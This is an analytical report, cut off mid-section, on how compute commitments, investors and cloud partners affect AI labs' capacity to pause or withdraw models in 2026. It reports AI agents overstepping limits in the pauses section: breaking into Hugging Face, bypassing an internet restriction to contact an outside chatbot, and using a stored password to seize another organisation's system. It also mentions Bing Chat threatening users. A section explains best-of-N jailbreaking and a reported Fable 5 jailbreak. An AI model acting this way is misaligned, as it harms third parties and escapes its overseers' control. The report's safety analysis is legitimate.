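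It is less clear whether Amazon would want to punish a cautious decision. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and lost $4 billion in sales, 48% of which would have gone through the three clouds. At a fee of 35 cents per dollar of sales, the clouds would lose about $670 million in total, and less if customers switched to other models on the same cloud. A lasting 1% fall in Anthropic's share price from $83 would cost Amazon alone almost $1.6 billion. Amazon's interest therefore lies mainly in Anthropic's long-term value. It should welcome a delay that prevents a serious accident, but object to one that lets competitors take Anthropic's customers permanently.

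Google's interests are more mixed because Gemini competes directly with Claude. A delay at Anthropic would reduce the value of Google's stake but could bring Gemini new customers. Google might even prefer Anthropic to be slower and more careful for competitive reasons unrelated to safety.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Class N shareholders could not outvote him if he kept that promise, but Anthropic would still need computing power for its next model. Most of the companies able to supply it are partners whose sales might suffer from a delay.

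Anthropic's financing agreements with Amazon and Google are now public, with some redactions. US rules let a company redact terms only if they are confidential and not material to investors, so Anthropic could hardly have redacted a partner's veto over new models. But Rijo's inventory of the 33 attached documents lists no contract for cloud services or for reselling Claude. Those contracts are the most likely to contain exclusivity or parity terms like the ones FTC staff found.

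## Long-term compute commitments and the cost of pausing

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up less than a third of its computing commitments. Most of the rest will go to companies that lease it chips, to smaller data-centre operators, and to SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary competes with Anthropic. OpenAI has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. A lab with bills like these might hesitate to stop training while it fixes a safety problem, because it would be paying for machines that brought in no revenue. Both labs did stop some of their training in 2026, which is some evidence of how strong this pressure is.

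### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's October prospectus left its total compute commitments blank, and journalists who added up the named contracts got roughly $800 billion. The amendment of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

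Anthropic could avoid paying part of this total. Eight days earlier, when it was $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining 76% or so was firm. In September, Reuters had found a similar proportion in a confidential draft that listed $518 billion of spending over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

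Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, Tom's Hardware found. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the three large cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. If a data centre opens late, Anthropic has less computing capacity but doesn't pay for what is missing.

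The table lists the main contracts and the ways to exit them. The combined minimum for the three clouds is the November figure. It is higher than October's because Google's share rose to $121.3 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion | If the cloud company materially breaches the contract, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
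| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX's AI subsidiary | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | If Nscale materially breaches the contract or misses targets for delivery or availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | If Lambda materially breaches the contract, misses delivery milestones, or fails to lease a building in time |
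| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion | If AMD materially breaches the contract |

Nearly all these exits depend on the supplier failing to do its part, and none excuses Anthropic if it stops work because a model looks dangerous. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, but a lab that chose to pause could hardly rely on such a clause. The cloud contracts are not public, so they may contain a clause that covers a pause, but a right to suspend billions of dollars in payments would probably matter enough to investors to appear in the prospectus.

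While chips are scarce, a supplier could cheaply offer a lab the right to suspend part of its minimum payments during a declared safety pause. If Anthropic suspended a tenth of its payments, for example, the supplier could rent the idle machines to another customer. The right would be expensive only in a glut, when the supplier would struggle to find one.

### A supplier that can also leave

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that was formerly Elon Musk's company xAI, makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). They then expanded the deal several times. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

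The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because neither side can cancel only during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can end the relevant agreement on 90 days' notice, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. This is the closest any of Anthropic's large contracts comes to letting it leave for safety reasons. If Anthropic decided on a long pause, it could give notice and owe three months' more fees, at most about $9.3 billion. To resume, it would have to find new capacity, probably in the same shortage that led it to rent from a competitor.

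SpaceX has the same right, and the published terms do not require it to give a reason. It could take back the machines to train Grok, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic three months later, so he does not seem to choose customers by his opinion of them. SpaceX would also lose a lot of money by taking the machines back. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic.

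But SpaceX's loss might be brief. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new computing was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. SpaceX could probably replace a customer fairly quickly, so its threat to leave is more believable than Broadcom's. If it left, Anthropic would need to move a large part of its work within 90 days.

### Broadcom's notes

Rijo found that the contract allows Anthropic to use its $42 billion of convertible notes only to pay rent to Broadcom, not to raise cash. Instead of paying the interest in cash, Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter, so the next quarter's interest is slightly larger.

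The 13% rate applies to notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period, while other notes carry 9%. UA.News links the 13% rate to missed revenue conditions.

If Anthropic covered $2 billion of rent with notes at 9%, with interest added every quarter, it would owe about $2.19 billion after a year. At 13%, it would owe about $2.27 billion, or roughly $90 million more. The 15% discount on conversion would cost its shareholders more, because Broadcom would receive about $2.35 billion of shares for $2 billion of debt. These are substantial penalties for one quarter's rent, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It can also pay the rent in cash, since the deal does not appear to require it to issue notes. The terms would become a threat if sales stayed low for years and Anthropic ran short of other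 money.

### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about its contracts. It has committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but Foley describes OpenAI's Amazon arrangement only as a plan to buy capacity on Trainium chips, which may leave the company more freedom. OpenAI is also working with Oracle on the Stargate data centres and with Broadcom on Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models. Outsiders can tell little from the announced sizes of such projects about what OpenAI would owe if it used less capacity than expected.

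OpenAI's sales in 2025 were far too small to pay for its computing. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, almost half of which it paid to Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the research firm capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the audited figures and the Financial Times verified them. Investors had to cover the gap, so a pause at OpenAI could do more damage by discouraging them than by reducing sales. If investors took the pause as a sign that the company was falling behind, OpenAI might struggle to pay its suppliers.

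### How a commitment affects a decision to pause

A company that rents computing by the hour can stop paying when it stops training, while one with a take-or-pay contract must keep paying but can use the machines for something else. How much the contract affects a decision to pause therefore depends on how valuable those other uses are.

Let *F* be the fee for the capacity a pause frees, *V* what that capacity could earn in its next best use, and *L* the sales the lab expects to lose because its next model will arrive later. Under a pay-as-you-go contract, the lab can give up the capacity and save the fee, so the pause costs *L* − *F*. Under take-or-pay, the lab owes the fee either way but can put the capacity to its next best use, so the pause costs *L* − *V*. If *V* is larger than *F*, a pay-as-you-go customer would also keep the capacity and use it, and the pause would cost the same under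 both contracts. Take-or-pay therefore makes pausing more expensive only when *F* is larger than *V*, and the added cost is *F* − *V*.

Take-or-pay also changes the supplier's interests. A cloud company loses *F* when a lab pauses under pay-as-you-go, so it has an immediate reason to complain. Under take-or-pay, it still receives the money and can save some electricity. The pressure for a faster release then comes from the lab's own managers, who have to find the revenue to meet the bill, even if no one at Amazon or Google asks for one.

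Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while its bills from suppliers are largely fixed. To meet those bills, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. It has been offering them discounts in return for minimum spending over several years, which would pass some of its take-or-pay burden on to them.

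### A two-week pause

At $3.1 billion a month, two weeks of SpaceXAI's capacity costs about $1.43 billion. Assuming Anthropic used 30% of that capacity for training, a two-week training pause would leave about $430 million of paid capacity idle.

Suppose delaying the next model would cost Anthropic $600 million in sales. Under pay-as-you-go, the pause would cost $170 million, because Anthropic would save the $430 million fee. Under take-or-pay, with no other use for the machines, it would cost the full $600 million. A board that valued the safety benefit at $400 million would pause under pay-as-you-go but not under take-or-pay.

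The assumption that the machines would stand idle is doubtful, though, because Anthropic is short of computing. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing spending, on short-term capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a pause in training had freed machines to serve customers, Anthropic could have bought less of this expensive capacity.

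In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made nearly $7 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. To recover the $430 million fee, the freed machines would need to earn only about a seventh of that average. They would probably earn less than the average, because the most valuable customers already have access and some chips suit training better than serving, but needing only a seventh leaves a wide margin. During a shortage, a short training pause might therefore cost Anthropic nothing in the short run and even raise its sales.

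Anthropic does not disclose how much of its computing goes to training alone. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use together take at least 66%. If a pause stopped all three, about $940 million of SpaceXAI's capacity would need another use, and customers might not want that much at once.

Shifting machines from training to serving customers also works only if the models those customers use are safe enough to keep running. In June, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards. A lab in that position keeps paying for compute while it loses sales of its best products, though some customers will use its older models instead. A take-or-pay contract therefore discourages a lab from withdrawing a model from sale more than it discourages the lab from stopping training on the next one.

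### When a pause becomes unaffordable

Anthropic could pause training for a few weeks without endangering its ability to pay. After its listing and the private placement, it had roughly $250 billion in cash, investments and credit. That is more than three times what falls due in the year to September 2027, so it could pay every compute bill that year without selling anything.

Payments rise from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 onwards, if the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments, as it seems to. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to grow by more than 70% to cover these payments alone, without staff or the cloud companies' sales fees. Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate of 47% would be enough. If Anthropic slowed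 the development of new models and its revenue stopped growing for two years as a result, it would have to spend its reserves, cancel what it could and ask its suppliers for better terms.

Suppliers and lenders would gain real power over safety decisions if a lab came close to default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A lender whose borrower is about to default can usually demand new conditions in return for more time. It could ask for a plan to raise revenue without mentioning safety, and the quickest plan might be to release a model that Anthropic had been holding back.

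Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic left room for disappointment by planning its computing around a low-growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat nine times out of ten. That is a sensible policy for a lab that might need to slow down, but he described it before Anthropic signed most of its present commitments. Such a forecast also assumes that the company is trying to grow, so a deliberate slowdown could produce worse results than the forecast.

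In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, but his company, Anthropic, kept increasing its compute commitments over the following weeks. Those commitments are compatible with his call if Anthropic expects to use the new capacity mainly to serve customers, or if all the labs slow down together and none of them loses customers to the others. They conflict with it if Anthropic has to slow down alone, which Mowshowitz believes it has no intention of doing.

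### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused first. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This training prepares models for release by rewarding them for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

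The second pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools such as web browsers (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It set no end date, saying only that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It later shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

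The announcement did not apply to OpenAI's less capable models, so the company could still use its compute to serve them. The restriction on tools may have made the September pause more expensive than the August one, because much of the demand for the newest models comes from people who use them as agents.

Over the summer, Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its models had reached live computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. In one case, an early model found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the training pause lasted several weeks.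 Anthropic continued to sell Claude and released new versions in September.

Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic warned investors that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

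At the end of November, after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. It said the six-week delay was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work while smaller research projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. This may be the same model whose delay the prospectus had disclosed, so adding the two delays could count some weeks twice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

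A six-week halt to 30% of the work would leave about $1.3 billion of capacity to fill on the SpaceXAI contract alone, but Anthropic still went ahead with the halt. OpenAI also paused twice while it owed far more than it could pay from its own revenue. These decisions are good evidence that large compute commitments do not prevent a lab from stopping part of its work for several weeks.

They are weaker evidence about a long or complete halt. During its pauses, Anthropic could keep selling Claude and had plenty of other uses for its machines, so these were the kind of pauses that a take-or-pay contract makes least expensive. The labs may have chosen limited pauses because of the cost. But the incidents concerned particular tests and training runs, so limited pauses would have made sense regardless of cost.

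NDTV's report on the prospectus mentions no objection from a supplier or lender. Such objections would usually be private, so this is weak evidence that nobody objected, but suppliers also had few reasons to object. They still received their minimum payments, and those that owned shares in Anthropic had more to lose from a serious accident than from a delay of a few weeks.

Anthropic may soon face a harder test. According to the November amendment, the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. At that point, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, requires additional precautions. If those precautions took many months, Anthropic would have to delay its best models just when its compute bills are due to rise most steeply.

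### Circular financing

Suppliers increasingly finance the labs' purchases from them. For example, Anthropic can use AMD's investment of up to $5 billion to pay what it owes AMD. Critics call this circular financing and have two main complaints about it.

A supplier that invests in its own customer can exaggerate demand. If a chipmaker gives a lab $5 billion and the lab spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales that no outside customer has paid for. It may also report a profit on its shares in the lab. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its investments in private companies, mainly because its Anthropic stock rose in value. Investors who see both figures may overestimate how much the rest of the economy is willing to pay for AI.

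This complaint fits OpenAI in 2025 better than Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue, so investors' money must have paid some of its suppliers. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its computing cost less than $10 billion. Even at OpenAI, the circular flow of money was mostly in its spending, since Microsoft and SoftBank, two of its investors, provided only about 9% of its revenue. Anthropic has real demand from outside customers, but it has not yet shown that this demand can pay for the much larger capacity it has ordered.

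The second complaint is that the same companies would all lose money together. For example, the lenders who finance Anthropic's leased TPU chips rely on Broadcom's credit more than on Anthropic's, as Forkast explains. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of an earlier $35 billion arrangement of this kind. If that is separate from its October guarantee, which could reach $43 billion, Broadcom might have to cover about $72 billion while also holding Anthropic's notes in place of rent. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argues that supplier guarantees can make each loan safer for the lender while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

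Defenders of these arrangements regard them as a normal way to sell expensive equipment. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer guarantees because its competitor Nvidia also supports the financing of some large customers. At least one cloud company has said publicly that its investment in a lab was separate from the lab's purchases, although FTC staff found documents that suggest otherwise. Anthropic has looked for an alternative, telling investors that going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

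A lab financed by outside shareholders can buy chips from the best supplier and does not have to meet a chipmaker's conditions to receive its next instalment of funding, but it still has to pay for the chips. If a long safety pause stopped Anthropic's growth, Broadcom could have to honour its guarantees, SpaceX could lose about a third of its revenue, and Amazon and Google could lose sales and much of the value of their shares in Anthropic. Each company could then have a reason to press for an early end to the pause, even if none had objected to the shorter pauses of 2026.

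## When partners deploy a lab's models under their own safeguards

A lab can pause training on its own, but it shares control of its released models with the companies that resell them. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic applies some of the safeguards and the cloud company applies others, and the split varies by cloud.

### From the model to the user

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on Claude and buys the model through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from many developers. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse certain requests and requires the bank to follow its usage policy. The bank writes the system instructions, which set the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. AWS runs the model and looks for abuse. Trained refusals vary between model families and even between versions within one family,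 as AWS tells its public-sector customers, so an upgrade may change what the bank's assistant will discuss.

Misuse filters, or classifiers, check prompts and answers for harmful content. Anthropic's own filters come with its strongest models wherever it sells them. One is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. AWS said at the launch that if a Bedrock customer sends Fable a harmful prompt, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and the customer pays only the Opus price.

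AWS adds automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the model developer's. If these checks find a possible breach, AWS can email the customer for an explanation. It can suspend customers who break the terms or don't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the customer is a bank, AWS deals with the bank, so the bank will usually have to identify and block the person who typed the prompt.

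Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic on Fable, even for customers whose data nobody stores, and that these rules "follow the model" onto every cloud. But AWS owns and operates the accounts that run each developer's models on Bedrock, and developers cannot access those accounts. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS had no reason to refuse, but a lab that wanted to withdraw a model against its partner's wishes might have to enforce a contract first.

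### How the arrangements differ

The table shows who did what in late 2026.

| Service | Who runs the model | Who controls the stored data | Who reviews flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, under its own terms | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

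Some large customers have exemptions or can arrange to store the data themselves.

Microsoft treats the two labs very differently. Its licence lets it run OpenAI's models itself. Microsoft tells customers that it filters prompts and answers, and that its staff look for patterns of use that break its own Code of Conduct. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, these reviewers see only data that the monitoring system has flagged, and those who cover services deployed in the European Economic Area work there. OpenAI has no access to any of this. In *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft promises customers that no model provider does, "including close partners like OpenAI". A user whom OpenAI has banned from ChatGPT could therefore keep using its models through Azure, and OpenAI would have no logs that revealed it.

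Microsoft says Anthropic operates Claude on Azure and is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data under privacy law. Microsoft supplies the connection and manages customers' identities and access. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can flag a conversation for Anthropic's staff to review, and the data may then leave Azure. This lets the lab enforce its own policy, but some customers dislike it. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, bars staff from using Anthropic's models through Azure because of how the data is handled.

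According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, stored Fable conversations stay inside Google's systems on Google Cloud and inside Amazon's on Bedrock. The document does not specify whether Anthropic's staff or Google's would review a flagged conversation on Google Cloud.

A lab can still influence what its partner monitors. AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days by default, but for most of OpenAI's models it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS runs both services, so the difference probably comes from what each lab asked for.

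### Claude Fable and the 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule with Fable 5. Many business customers had previously used Claude with "zero data retention", under which nobody stores their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic argued that this was no longer safe for models as capable as Mythos because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

Its main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets around the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system with a month of logs can recognise these slightly odd requests as a single attack, but a filter that judges each prompt separately can't connect them.

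An attack can also be harder to detect when each company holds only its own logs. Suppose an attacker sends 100 variations of a request through Anthropic, 100 through Amazon Bedrock and 100 through Google Cloud, and each company raises an alarm at 150. None of them will notice the attack unless they combine their records.

At first Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 on Bedrock to let AWS send it their prompts and answers. Anthropic would keep these for 30 days and might have people read some of them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS and the developer had never seen it. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, complained that the new terms ended Bedrock's neutrality between customers and labs. According to InfoQ, a German user called the terms a "deal breaker", and another user pointed out that US hospitals could not legally share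 patients' data with Anthropic without a separate agreement.

Microsoft, which was also selling Claude to others, objected as a customer. It restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The restriction came within a day or so of the launch.

The dispute seems to have cost Anthropic sales. The company discussed the problem in its October prospectus, and Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. He also mentions customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so the effect of the retention rule alone is unclear.

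Anthropic changed its approach on Bedrock when it released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. AWS announced that Amazon's own staff would now review flagged conversations and that customers no longer had to share anything with Anthropic. By late November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS was not sending customers' content to any model provider, even for accounts that still had the old setting.

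Anthropic also announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its automated monitoring still examines conversations over time, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Warnings go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits all three cloud companies and more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks, with helping to design it.

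This is one of the clearest known cases of commercial pressure changing a lab's safety measure, although most of the pressure came from customers rather than cloud providers. Competition probably contributed too. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' data, as Willing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

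The permanent system may weaken safety only slightly. A bank's own staff are well placed to recognise a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and they may judge a warning better than an outsider. They are a poor check on misuse that the bank's managers have approved, but a large regulated bank is an unlikely source of cyberattacks. The greater risk is that an attacker who uses several companies' accounts is harder to detect, because customers' logs remain separate. Anthropic has not explained how far its monitoring can compare one customer's traffic with another's.

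The temporary arrangement leaves a larger gap. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic argued in June that checking each conversation separately was not enough for this model. It then let some of its largest customers rely on real-time checks for several months, though it can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

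### GPT-4 in India and the launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to share safety decisions more formally through a joint Deployment Safety Board, the committee whose approvals Altman allegedly misreported to OpenAI's directors. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one would need a joint review before its first release or its use in a product. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

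In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings, which draw on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Both men have left OpenAI, and Amodei runs its main competitor, so their memos may not be neutral. But the account fits the 2023 complaint by OpenAI's directors about a GPT-4 test that the committee had not approved.

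The test gave Microsoft an early warning of what could go wrong. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reported that the chatbot was already behaving badly in India by late November 2022, months before its launch in the West.

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 although OpenAI had warned it to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Lokmat Times. The chatbot threatened some users and tried to make others doubt what they knew. These exchanges became known as the "Sydney" conversations, after the chatbot's internal name. The reported harm was unpleasant but not dangerous. A more capable model with the same faults could do much more damage, and a review before release should catch such cases.

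In both episodes the lab urged caution and the partner went ahead. OpenAI could do little to stop Microsoft, because Microsoft had a licence to use the models and a few of its teams had access to their code and weights. It could put GPT-4 into Bing without OpenAI's help. The board's approval was a promise between the two companies, and nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft was penalised for ignoring it. A partner that tried to influence a lab through the shares and compute contracts described earlier would have to persuade the lab to take a risk, whereas Microsoft could take the risk itself because it had its own copy of the model.

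A shared committee may also blur responsibility. If OpenAI's staff expected the board to catch problems before a launch, and Microsoft considered its own test too small to count as a launch, nobody would have examined the model properly before it reached Indian users. It is not known whether Microsoft made that argument. Any rule that requires approval for a "deployment" needs to specify whether that includes a trial on unsuspecting members of the public.

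### Partners that act more cautiously than the lab

In 2025 Microsoft was more careful with a model from xAI. It had brought other new models to Azure quickly earlier that year, but it offered Grok 4 only in a limited preview because of safety concerns, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Microsoft had much less at stake than it had with Bing. Because it could sell many other models on Azure, it could be strict with Grok. A delay did it little harm, while a scandal could have embarrassed it in front of its business customers.

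Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak for Fable 5 had much larger consequences. Its researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the model's launch on 9 June 2026 and said it gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed.

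The next day, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. It then barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

Experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic called it a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said users could easily get the same results from other models. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Her view carries some weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic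 had provided it.

Amazon's motives are also open to question because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. But a deliberate attack would have been an odd choice, because Amazon lost Fable as a product on Bedrock and the ban threatened the value of its stake in Anthropic. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's most capable models, not only Anthropic's. The claim that the subject came up by chance comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to protect the company.

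Jassy's call was probably the trigger but not the only cause. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Still, the episode shows that a partner can have influence that appears in no contract, because officials listen when one of the world's largest cloud companies reports a security problem. A partner could use that access either to damage a competitor or to stop a dangerous model that a lab refused to withdraw, and officials with a few hours to decide would struggle to tell which it was doing.

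### Larger staffs and what they look for

Cloud companies answer concerns about their role by citing their own safeguards and their long experience with security and compliance. Amazon's report on Fable lends this some support, because Amazon's researchers found a weakness within days that Anthropic's own safeguards had not caught.

However, some of the cloud providers' security work addresses dangers from the model itself. Microsoft investigates key models before hosting them, partly because an attacker can hide malicious software inside one. It also isolates each model so that it cannot attack Azure, because it treats models as "just software". These precautions protect Microsoft and its customers, but they do little to prevent a customer from misusing a model.

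Cloud providers have a mixed record on misuse. In an earlier version of the same guidance on abuse detection, from April 2026, two months before Fable, AWS described its monitoring on Bedrock as fully automated. It introduced review by its own staff because Anthropic required human review of Fable traffic. AWS was not unusually lax, since Anthropic had offered some customers zero data retention before then, but in this case Anthropic raised the standard.

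Microsoft already had human reviewers for OpenAI's models. Its larger customers can apply to change this monitoring, for example because they handle confidential data. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. As with Anthropic's exemptions, the customers who bring in the most money are the most likely to escape the closest scrutiny. These customers are easier to identify and have more to lose from a scandal, which partly justifies treating them differently.

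Cloud providers have a stronger case on privacy and legal compliance. A hospital or bank has often spent months approving AWS, and it can add a new model under the same contract without trusting another company with its records. But AWS made mistakes even here. It released the setting that sent customers' data to Anthropic at the same moment as Fable 5, without advance notice to security teams. Companies could block the setting, but AWS explained how only in a subsection of the technical documentation. AWS also recorded changes to the setting in a separate log, so companies that monitored Bedrock in the usual way would have missed them. AWS later published advice on keeping Fable apart from other work.

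Privacy protection can also make misuse harder to detect. Customers trusted Bedrock because AWS kept their conversations from the labs, but this also prevented Anthropic from looking for attacks that ran across Bedrock and its own service. AWS could partly solve this problem by sending Anthropic the technical signs of an attack, such as a pattern of repeated prompts, without the customer's text. Neither company has announced such an arrangement for Fable.

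## The 2026 Pentagon dispute: how Anthropic's partners and investors responded

In early 2026 the US military demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal was a safety decision that also threatened its partners, because the largest of them sell to the military.

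### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

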